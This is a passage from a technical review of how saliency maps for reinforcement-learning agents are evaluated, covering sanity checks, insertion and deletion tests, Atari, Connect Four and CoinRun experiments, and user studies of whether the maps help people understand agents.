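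Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself remains visible in the map.

Many game screens are mostly black, so a black baseline can make a saliency map concentrated whatever the network has learned. Every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero. If 5% of the pixels are not black, the map's Gini index is at least 0.95, even for an untrained agent.

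Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence on its own that a map is faithful to the agent. A method could add up all the network's weights, convert the sum into a pixel position and mark only that pixel. Randomising a layer would almost certainly move the mark, so the method would pass, even though its perfectly concentrated maps would be useless for explaining what the agent does.

Failing a sanity check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained on different labels with a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. The custom Pong of Beylier and colleagues is a similar test for agents, because agents with different rewards see the same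 two balls. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. Random weights may also make the network's output less smooth, so a gradient map could change partly because it has become noisier.

### Changing pixels in order of saliency

A more direct test changes the screen but not the network. In a deletion test, researchers cover screen pixels in order of their brightness on the map, starting with the brightest, and run the network after each step. If the map is faithful, the output falls quickly, so the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers pixels in the same order. A faithful map then makes the output rise quickly, so the area is large.

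The insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels. Squaring the scores of map D, one of the ten-cell examples used earlier to compare measures, raised its Gini index from 0.50 to 0.76 but kept its cells in the same order, so its insertion and deletion curves would not change. Shuffling the scores among the cells changes the curves but not the Gini index. Concentration and faithfulness are therefore separate properties, and any link between them must come from how particular methods and networks behave.

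### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the sanity check and an insertion test to DQN agents. To their knowledge, nobody had compared the faithfulness of saliency methods for agents in this way before. The agents were good at Breakout and Space Invaders but poor at Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The study compared five perturbation methods:

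- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues under another name.
- RISE covers random parts of the screen many times and gives each pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into small regions of similar pixels, removes random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.
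- SARFA, described earlier, tries to keep only what bears on the chosen action.

Perturbation methods have many settings, such as the size and colour of the patch. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on a small set of game states and chose those that did best on the insertion test without taking more than about three seconds per map.

The sanity check used 1,000 states per game to measure how strongly each method's saliency maps depend on the agent's weights. For most methods, the dependence was about as strong as it is for the best gradient methods in image classifiers. LIME's result was suspicious on one similarity measure, probably because its regions have the same hard edges for every network. Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, since its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized.

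To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering each spot with black instead of blurring it made almost no difference. Scoring the change in only the chosen action, instead of in all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why this repair works. Suppose blurring a spot changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and the output layer multiplies that layer by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of $n$ actions. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average Noise Sensitivity score is

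$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \sigma^2\, \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

A spot that strongly disturbs the hidden layer is therefore likely to be bright whatever the output weights are. The change in a single action's output, $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, can be positive or negative depending on the weights, so randomising them scrambles a map of this change.

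The blur method produced many of the focused maps in earlier sections, including those of the Pong agent and the LUSR driving agent. A bright spot in such a map may show where the network is sensitive, but not whether that sensitivity affects the chosen action. But the method found the planted hint pixels, so it can detect a feature that dominates the policy.

In the insertion test, Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They covered the rest with either black, which resembles the background of most Atari games, or random noise. They tracked the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage (here, the Q-value minus the average over all actions), which reflects the choice of action.

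The table gives the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man from Huber and colleagues. Larger areas are better, and the row for LIME averages its three versions.

| Method | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
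| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 2.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 | −0.41 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best for the Q-value and SARFA did best for the advantage, but only when the test covered pixels in a way that suited the method. With black patches, Occlusion had the best score in the first column and scored below the random map in the second. With grey patches, these results were reversed. Results in Frostbite were similar. In Breakout, where scores varied most between states, LIME did best on most of the measures.

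The two outputs also depend on different features. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while the other methods often did. The score helps to predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. A SARFA map could therefore be narrower than an Occlusion map of the same agent and frame, and both could be correct because they explain different outputs.

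Some of the differences may come from the test itself. Huber and colleagues divide each Q-value by its value on the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. If the area is the curve's average height, a score of 3.08 means that the agent valued partly covered screens about three times as highly as the complete one. This could happen if the test uncovers the parts of the screen that lower the Q-value last. Occlusion gives a low score to anything whose removal raises the Q-value, such as a dangerous ghost, so the test uncovers it late. Noise Sensitivity squares the change, which removes its sign, and would rank the same ghost near the top. Its low score may partly reflect this, even if it correctly identifies what affects the agent.

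### Connect Four with hidden colours

Covering part of an Atari screen creates an image that the agent never saw in training. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) avoids this problem by training Connect Four agents on incomplete information. In Connect Four, two players drop pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four of their own.

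The network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty fields. To hide the colour of a piece, the researchers set its entry in the first two grids to zero. The third grid still shows that the field is occupied, so the agent can always make a legal move.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained three PPO agents by self-play. The first always saw every colour, the second played with anywhere from none to half of the colours hidden, and the third with anywhere from none to all hidden. When they could see every colour, the agents won 94%, 66% and 47% of games, respectively, against a search program that simulated 1,000 games per move. Training with hidden colours therefore made the agents weaker, but the researchers still could not beat the second agent themselves, and they used it to compare saliency methods.

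In the tournament, each side consists of a masker and a player. The masker receives the full board, computes which move the agent would make, and uses a saliency method to rank the pieces by importance to that move. It then reveals the colours of the top-ranked half. The player, which is the same agent on both sides, chooses its move from this partial board. If a method selects the pieces that matter, its side should win more games.

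Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Three methods did best and about equally well:

- DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, which give each feature its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed.
- Guided backpropagation is the method that failed the original sanity check.
- The Frank–Wolfe method searches directly for a small set of colours that keeps the agent's output the same.

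Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related DeepTaylor method were weaker, and SmoothGrad was the weakest. Every method revealed the same number of pieces, so a more concentrated map gave no advantage, and the ranking reflects only which pieces each method selected.

Wäldchen and colleagues also checked the maps against known answers, using 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The agent presumably chose the move because of the three pieces it completes into a line, so a good map should rank those pieces highest. DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well on this test too. The Frank–Wolfe method did much worse, because it often found pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. A small set of features can therefore reproduce an agent's choice without being the reason for that choice on the full board.

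Guided backpropagation's success fits the finding that sanity checks depend on the task. A Connect Four board has no edges or textures for a map to copy, so the weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found with photographs may not matter there. For the same reason, a good result on a 42-cell board is limited evidence that the method would work on an Atari screen.

### How concentration and faithfulness come apart

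Redundant features can make a less faithful map look more concentrated. Suppose an agent's output depends on two of ten features, and that it takes whichever is larger:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2), \qquad x_1 = 1.00,\quad x_2 = 0.99$$

The two features might be two objects that give nearly the same information, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Covering a feature, by setting it to zero, lowers the output by 0.01 for the first and by nothing for the second. When the scores are scaled to sum to 1, both methods give all the credit to the first feature. If $x_2$ rose to 1.01, all the credit would move to the second, although the agent would be doing the same thing.

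Shapley values divide the credit almost equally between the two features. Revealing the first feature adds 1.00 to the output if it comes before the second and 0.01 if it comes after, an average of 0.505. Revealing the second adds 0.99 if it comes before the first and nothing if it comes after, an average of 0.495. In the table, each area is the average output over the ten steps, and features with equal saliency come in random order.

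| Map | Shares of the two features | Gini index | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or covering one feature at a time | 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The gradient map is more concentrated but wrongly implies that the second feature is irrelevant. An insertion test doesn't reveal this error, because uncovering the first feature is enough to restore the output. A deletion test does, since the output stays high until the second feature is covered too. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because they thought it too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. This is a sensible reason, but without a deletion test their results provide little information about redundant features.

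In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) suspected that a black baseline makes saliency maps look sparse partly by hiding important features. They wanted to explain why an image classifier chose one class over another, such as the digit 0 over 6. Part of the evidence for a 0 is the black space where a 6 would have a stroke, but integrated gradients with a black baseline give that space no saliency.

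Their alternative baseline is a realistic image of the other class, which a generative network produces by changing the original image as little as possible. The table compares integrated gradients maps made with three different baselines. Each cell gives the Gini index, followed by a deletion score, which is higher if the network's preference for the original class falls faster as the brightest 100 features change.

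| Images | Black baseline | Real images of the other class | GANMEX baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.909 / 0.61 | 0.827 / 1.26 | 0.919 / 1.42 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.606 / 0.35 | 0.615 / 0.88 | 0.783 / 0.92 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.565 / 0.30 | 0.522 / 0.52 | 0.626 / 0.49 |

For handwritten digits, the black baseline gives almost the same Gini index as GANMEX but less than half the deletion score. Using real images as the baseline instead makes the maps of digits and photographs less concentrated but more faithful. For house numbers, the GANMEX maps are best on both measures, so concentration and faithfulness do not always conflict.

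The deletion test probably exaggerates the black baseline's weakness. Shih and colleagues changed each feature from $x$ to $1-x$, which turns black pixels white and can draw the missing stroke of a 6. The black baseline gives black pixels no saliency, so the test can't select them early. Still, missing the importance of black pixels could matter for agents. When a Breakout agent has tunnelled through the bricks, the black gap in the wall may raise its value estimate. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the gap no saliency, which would make the map look more concentrated.

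In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated and how faithful saliency maps were as they pruned an image classifier. They repeatedly removed the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining ones to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% with up to 70% of the weights removed, so differences between the maps are unlikely to come from differences in accuracy.

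The networks with the most concentrated maps did not have the most faithful ones. For plain gradients, the Gini index was highest with about 10% of the weights removed, and faithfulness was highest with about 20% removed. For integrated gradients, the Gini index was highest at about 20%, where the maps were no more faithful than those of the full network. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30% and was highest at 50–70%, where the maps had started to look noisier again.

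These results come from one kind of network and only ten image classes. Suwal and colleagues measured faithfulness by how fast accuracy fell as they replaced the map's brightest pixels with an average of their neighbours. A heavily pruned network might lose accuracy faster whichever pixels are replaced, so some of the apparent gain in faithfulness could be due to fragility. Repeating the test on each network with pixels replaced in random order would separate the two effects.

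### Objections to the tests, and replies

A common objection to insertion and deletion is that they feed the network unnatural inputs. Its output on a half-covered screen may be a poor guide to how it processes a full one. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely covered screen than to the original.

A method can even score well on covering tests by selecting pixels that form a feature missing from the original image. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a program searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept a classifier's answer at "bird" while all other pixels were random. The selected pixels formed the shape of a new bird's head that was not in the photograph. They call this a "superstimulus", and methods of this kind did far better than their competitors on covering tests. Such a map would be concentrated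 and would score well for faithfulness, but it would highlight a feature that the test had helped to create.

The choice of replacement is a related problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports deletion tests of several saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The tests used four ways of removing a patch. Two of them, "black" and "white", replaced the patch with a fixed value outside the range of the real scans. Another, attention masking, removes the patch from the network's internal calculations, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives areas for three of the saliency methods and for patches removed in random order, and lower areas are better.

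| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method is clearly better than random order, probably because the strange patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement, but the evidence for this is weaker because the two best methods swap places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. The network was also only moderately accurate, at 57%, although a map can be faithful to a bad network.

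Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes nearly eliminated its advantage. Its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of random order. Noise Sensitivity had a similar problem in Atari games, where combining all actions weakened the map's connection to the action the agent chose.

Attention masking is a good solution for transformers, but many game-playing agents use convolutional networks, which have no equivalent. Training the agent on hidden inputs works for any network but changes the agent the researchers wanted to explain. Even then, the Connect Four agent trained with up to all colours hidden often responded almost at random when few were visible, because its training gave it little reason to respond sensibly. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training agents to estimate values instead, since even an almost fully hidden board has a reasonable estimate, such as an even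 chance of winning.

For an existing Atari agent, the most practical approach is probably to follow Huber and colleagues, who use several replacements for the covered pixels and compare every result with a random map. If a map beats the random one only when the test covers pixels in the same way as the saliency method, the map shows how the agent responds to that particular change. This can be useful, since removing an object is a meaningful change in a game with a black background, but it does not establish which features matter in general.

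*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single map can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, including insertion and deletion. But the proof fixes in advance how the measures calculate the effect of changing a feature, so it does not settle whether to replace features with black, noise or something else.

Faithfulness measures can also be unstable. When Hedström and colleagues added slight noise to the inputs or the weights of image classifiers, one popular measure, faithfulness correlation, kept each of three saliency methods in its original rank about 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected from random ordering. A form of deletion test did so about 71% of the time. Hedström and colleagues still advise against dropping faithfulness tests, because simple measures such as entropy may reveal less about how the map relates to the model.

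Finally, insertion and deletion measure the output for one frame at a time, so a map that does well on both may not predict success over a whole episode. This gap may also explain the robot-arm results of Dai and colleagues.

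## Whether saliency explains why an agent acts

A saliency map can pass every test of faithfulness without explaining why the agent acts. A faithful map shows which parts of the input affect the agent's output when they change. Giving a reason for the agent's action means claiming that it has learned something, such as to aim at gaps in a wall, and this implies what the agent would do in situations that nobody has examined yet.

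### One map, three strategies

In Breakout, agents often open a gap at one end of the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. Suppose an agent does this in a frame where the gap is near the left edge. If positions run from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, the gap is at 0.1 and the agent aims at 0.1. Three invented rules would all produce this aim:

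- Aim at the gap, wherever it is.
- Aim at 0.1 if there is a gap at 0.1.
- Aim at 0.1 once ten bricks are missing.

If the condition does not hold, the agent aims at the middle, 0.5.

| Rule | Aim in the original frame | Aim with the gap covered by bricks | Saliency of the gap | Aim with the gap moved to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gap at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
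| Ten bricks missing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A method that covers one object at a time would make the same map for all three agents. Only the gap would be bright, so the map would be as concentrated as possible, and it would also be faithful. If gaps always opened on the left in training, the agents would also earn the same reward. They would behave differently if the gap were moved to the right. The agent that aims at gaps would follow it, the one that memorised a place would go back to the middle, and the one that counts bricks would keep shooting at a solid wall.

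Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues similarly speculated that one of their Breakout agents had no concept of a tunnel and simply hit the wall wherever it had already hit it.

### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues looked at how often researchers check the explanations they draw from saliency maps. In 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map, they found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 (87%) they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims (7%).

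Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three tests. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third test concerned a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Further games confirmed that it died mainly of suffocation.

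Many of the other claims would be hard to test as worded, such as that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, or that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when its saliency moves from the other cars to the mileage display. Eight claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent.

The percentages depend heavily on a single paper, which supplied 17 of the claims and tested none of them. Even so, only two of the 11 papers tested any explanation. The survey dates from 2019, but in 2025 Beylier and colleagues described much the same practice, in which researchers map one agent in a few situations and interpret the maps by eye.

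### Turning a map into a prediction

The remedy that Atrey and colleagues propose starts with the wording of the claim, which should have this form:

$$\{\text{objects } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned } \{R\} \text{, resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In Breakout, a researcher might see that the bricks are salient and infer that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. The researcher then looks for a change to the game that preserves the concept of a tunnel, such as sliding the tunnel sideways. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, the tunnel should stay about as bright on the saliency map in its new place.

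Changing the game's state is better than changing its pixels, because altered pixels can form an image that the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly. But changing the state can alter more than intended, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player also changes which enemies are near and which routes are open, and any of these changes could cause the result.

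They tested three claims with gradient, blur and object-covering maps.

**Tunnels in Breakout.** Atrey and colleagues tested the prediction that the tunnel's saliency would hardly change when the whole pattern of bricks moved sideways. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and they tried mirror images of the scene. The original saliency pattern did not return in any of these versions. They conclude that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, and that the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels does not hold for every tunnel.

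This result is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. An agent could aim equally well at two tunnels even if its output were more sensitive to one of them. Counting how often the ball reached the moved tunnel would test the agent's behaviour directly.

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game runs the same way every time. They tested this by resetting the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000.

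All four changes lowered the reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. The score's saliency varied over time almost as it did in the normal game. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object-covering maps. The map therefore correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but the score's brightness on the map was almost no help in predicting how the agent would behave when the score changed.

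The drop in reward also doesn't prove that the agent had memorised a route, because an unfamiliar score could disrupt the network in other ways. A stronger test would start a new game with the score the agent normally has halfway round the board. If the score guides its route, the agent should make the turns it usually makes with that score.

In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps than distant ones, as expected if the agent had learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies, where a negative correlation means that nearer enemies tended to be brighter.

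| Saliency method | Normal play | Enemies moved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Covering objects | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five |

With the blur method, all five correlations in normal play were weak but in the expected direction. Most of the relationship disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves, so something else that varies during play, such as the enemy's position, probably caused it. Someone who only observed normal play could therefore mistake the correlations for support for the claim.

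Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools and cannot explain behaviour without further experiments. The three failed predictions do not show how often such explanations are wrong, because the team chose behaviours that looked atypical, interesting or popular. Saliency maps are still useful for exploration. A player does not need the score to choose a route in Amidar, so few people would have thought to alter the score if the map had not highlighted it. The prediction from saliency held up in Beylier and colleagues' custom version of Pong, where the agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency.

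### Checking an explanation by editing the network

One team tested its explanation of a CoinRun agent inside the agent's network. The agent had no memory and failed about one level in 200. The researchers measured how much a middle layer contributed to the value estimate, rather than scoring pixels. They combined that layer's channels into a small number of features, many of which matched kinds of object, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

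These features helped the researchers interpret odd moments. For a single frame, the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98%, apparently because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the jump. When they edited the agent's weights, by contrast, they were testing a prediction. If the agent uses a certain feature to detect buzzsaws, removing that feature's influence from the weights should make the agent run into buzzsaws without otherwise changing how it plays. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent lost to each hazard.

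| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit caused the predicted failure and almost no others. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, which is not surprising because enemies can turn round. In the last row, making buzzsaws invisible raised losses by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the explanation leaves out.

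The edits confirmed how the agent detects hazards but did not show what it had learned to reach. The same agent ignored the coin when other researchers moved it.

The researchers also varied the number of training levels, and two of them judged whether each agent's features were interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. With 100 levels, agents completed about 63% of unseen levels, and the judges found 20% of the features interpretable on average. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. This suggests that agents that generalise well are easier to explain, but the judges were not fully blind to the number of levels, and a feature did not have to be concentrated to count as interpretable.

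### Explaining a reward function

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used maps and tests in the same order on a different kind of network, one that predicts reward. When people can't write down a reward for a task, they can train such a network and then train an agent on its predictions. These networks may also rely on shortcuts.

In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. The correct way to compute this reward is to find the goal in the frame before the move and check whether the agent covers it in the frame after. But for the network that predicted the reward, the gradient maps were bright almost exclusively in the frame after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned the simpler rule of outputting 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

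They tested this guess on handmade frames, and all three results fit it. With no goal in the frame, the network gave a reward of nearly 1 instead of 0. With two goals and the agent standing on one, it gave nearly 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it gave a large negative number.

Michaud and colleagues explained the reward network correctly, but their explanation did not predict how agents would behave. In a version of the world with two goals, the network's rewards were badly wrong, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true rewards. The network gave a reward of about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly less for standing elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a large positive number would change the output enormously without changing the best policy, whereas swapping the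 rewards of the two best states could change the policy completely. They also describe a case where the network's rule would be disastrous because an object that deletes all the goals would look extremely rewarding.

Atari gave a similar result. The reward network for Seaquest relied mostly on the score display, and its predictions became noisy when the display was missing. Removing the display lowered the score of agents trained on the network's rewards from 712 to 540. But it also lowered the score of agents trained on the true rewards, from 1,746 to 934. The agents with learned rewards therefore went from 41% of the other agents' score to 58%.

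### What a heat map leaves out

The grid-world network responded to the absence of a goal, which saliency maps could not highlight because an absent object has no pixels. The maps narrowed the search to one of the two frames, but only the handmade examples revealed the rule.

Relations between objects are missing as well. Let $y_b$ and $y_p$ be the heights of the ball and the agent's paddle in Pong, and compare two possible outputs:

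$$f_1 = y_b - y_p, \qquad f_2 = y_b + y_p$$

The gradients are 1 and −1 for $f_1$, and 1 and 1 for $f_2$. A saliency map uses their absolute values, so both outputs give the same map. An agent that moves up when $f_1$ is positive and down when it is negative will follow the ball, but an agent that uses $f_2$ in the same way will not.

Accounting for an agent's memory is difficult in practice. The blur method needs 256 runs of the network for the current frame alone. To include the previous 19 frames, a researcher would have to blur each spot in each frame and rerun the network from that frame to the present. This takes 256 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 53,760 runs for one decision and produces 20 maps that someone has to interpret together.

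A map of one decision also cannot show a plan spanning many. Before Greydanus and colleagues made their maps, they thought that the Pong agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shot at the top. They dropped this idea after seeing that the agent's policy depended on little besides its own paddle. But an agent that had already lured its opponent away might no longer need to check the opponent's position. Starting a rally with the opponent already at the bottom would be a better test. An agent that uses luring should shoot at the top at once, while one that replays a fixed sequence should play as usual.

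### What people learn from the maps

Maps could still be useful if they helped people judge agents or predict their actions. Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one trained with the planted hint pixels and one trained with random ones. The students first watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. The share who thought the agent trained with random hints had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. About two-thirds correctly identified the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent trained with planted hints.

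The maps probably caused most of this change, since many students mentioned the highlighted dots. But everyone saw the maps second, so a second viewing may have helped too. The hint pixels were also an unusually easy fault to spot.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether object saliency maps help people predict a Ms. Pac-Man agent's next move. After a short video, 40 people in two groups saw either three screenshots or the matching saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted correctly 56.5% of the time and the saliency map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference.

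The results behind this average varied widely between situations. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. It went down, as 60% of the people with maps expected, whereas 75% of those with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry. The maps helped here because the agent's priorities differed from a human player's. In another situation, the group with screenshots did better, perhaps because the maps did not show the walls or what each object was.

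Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared maps with a kind of explanation that comes closer to a reason. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets. It learned a separate Q-value for each type of reward $c$, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one, and added them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

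Reward bars chart the parts of the reward that an agent expects from each action, including both gains and losses. One study assigned 124 people with no background in AI to see saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants tried to predict 14 of the agent's decisions and then described how it worked.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086). The two explanations helped people notice different things. Only people with reward bars noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its allies. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen maps.

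More explanation did not always improve predictions. In three of the decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing.

The largest study to separate the effect of scene choice from that of saliency maps is *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short videos of them. Each video contained five scenes, chosen either at random or for their importance. A scene counted as important if the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best, and the selection also avoided scenes that were too similar.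 Half the participants saw saliency maps overlaid on the game.

Participants had to pick the better player in each of three pairs of agents and choose the objects that mattered most to each agent. The object score added points for right choices and subtracted them for wrong ones.

| Video | Correct choice of better agent | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random scenes with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
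| Important scenes | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important scenes with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing important scenes clearly helped in three of the four comparisons in the table. Adding maps did not significantly improve either measure. With random scenes, maps may have helped people pick the better agent (p = 0.062), but people who saw maps had lower object scores. With important scenes, people who saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them realised that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Maps were more useful than the choice of scenes for identifying where the agent got its information, but less useful for identifying its goals.

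Saliency maps have also been of limited help in research on image classifiers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps helped people notice some of the features a network used but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A review of such experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), concludes that maps do not generally help, and are of little use alone when showing where a network is sensitive does not reveal what it has detected there. With agents, people also have to work out how the highlighted object affects a long series of actions.

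None of these studies varied concentration alone. Huber, Weitz and colleagues chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that makes more selective maps. For the same Pac-Man network, the standard version highlighted nearly every object, while theirs highlighted mainly the area around the player. But every participant who saw maps saw the selective kind. The chess experiment of Puri and colleagues compared maps that highlighted few pieces with maps that highlighted many, but the maps also differed in which pieces they highlighted.

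The pilot studies of Huber, Weitz and colleagues hint at what such an experiment might find. Some participants thought an agent was good when its saliency was spread out, because it seemed to be considering more information, although the agent had not yet learned what was important. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. The belief that focus is a good sign may therefore be more common among researchers than among the people they make the maps for.

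A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could show two groups of people the same frames from good and bad agents, giving one group the original maps and the other the same maps with every score squared, which makes them look more concentrated. If the second group trusted the agents more but was no better at telling good ones from bad, the extra trust would come from how the researchers drew the maps.
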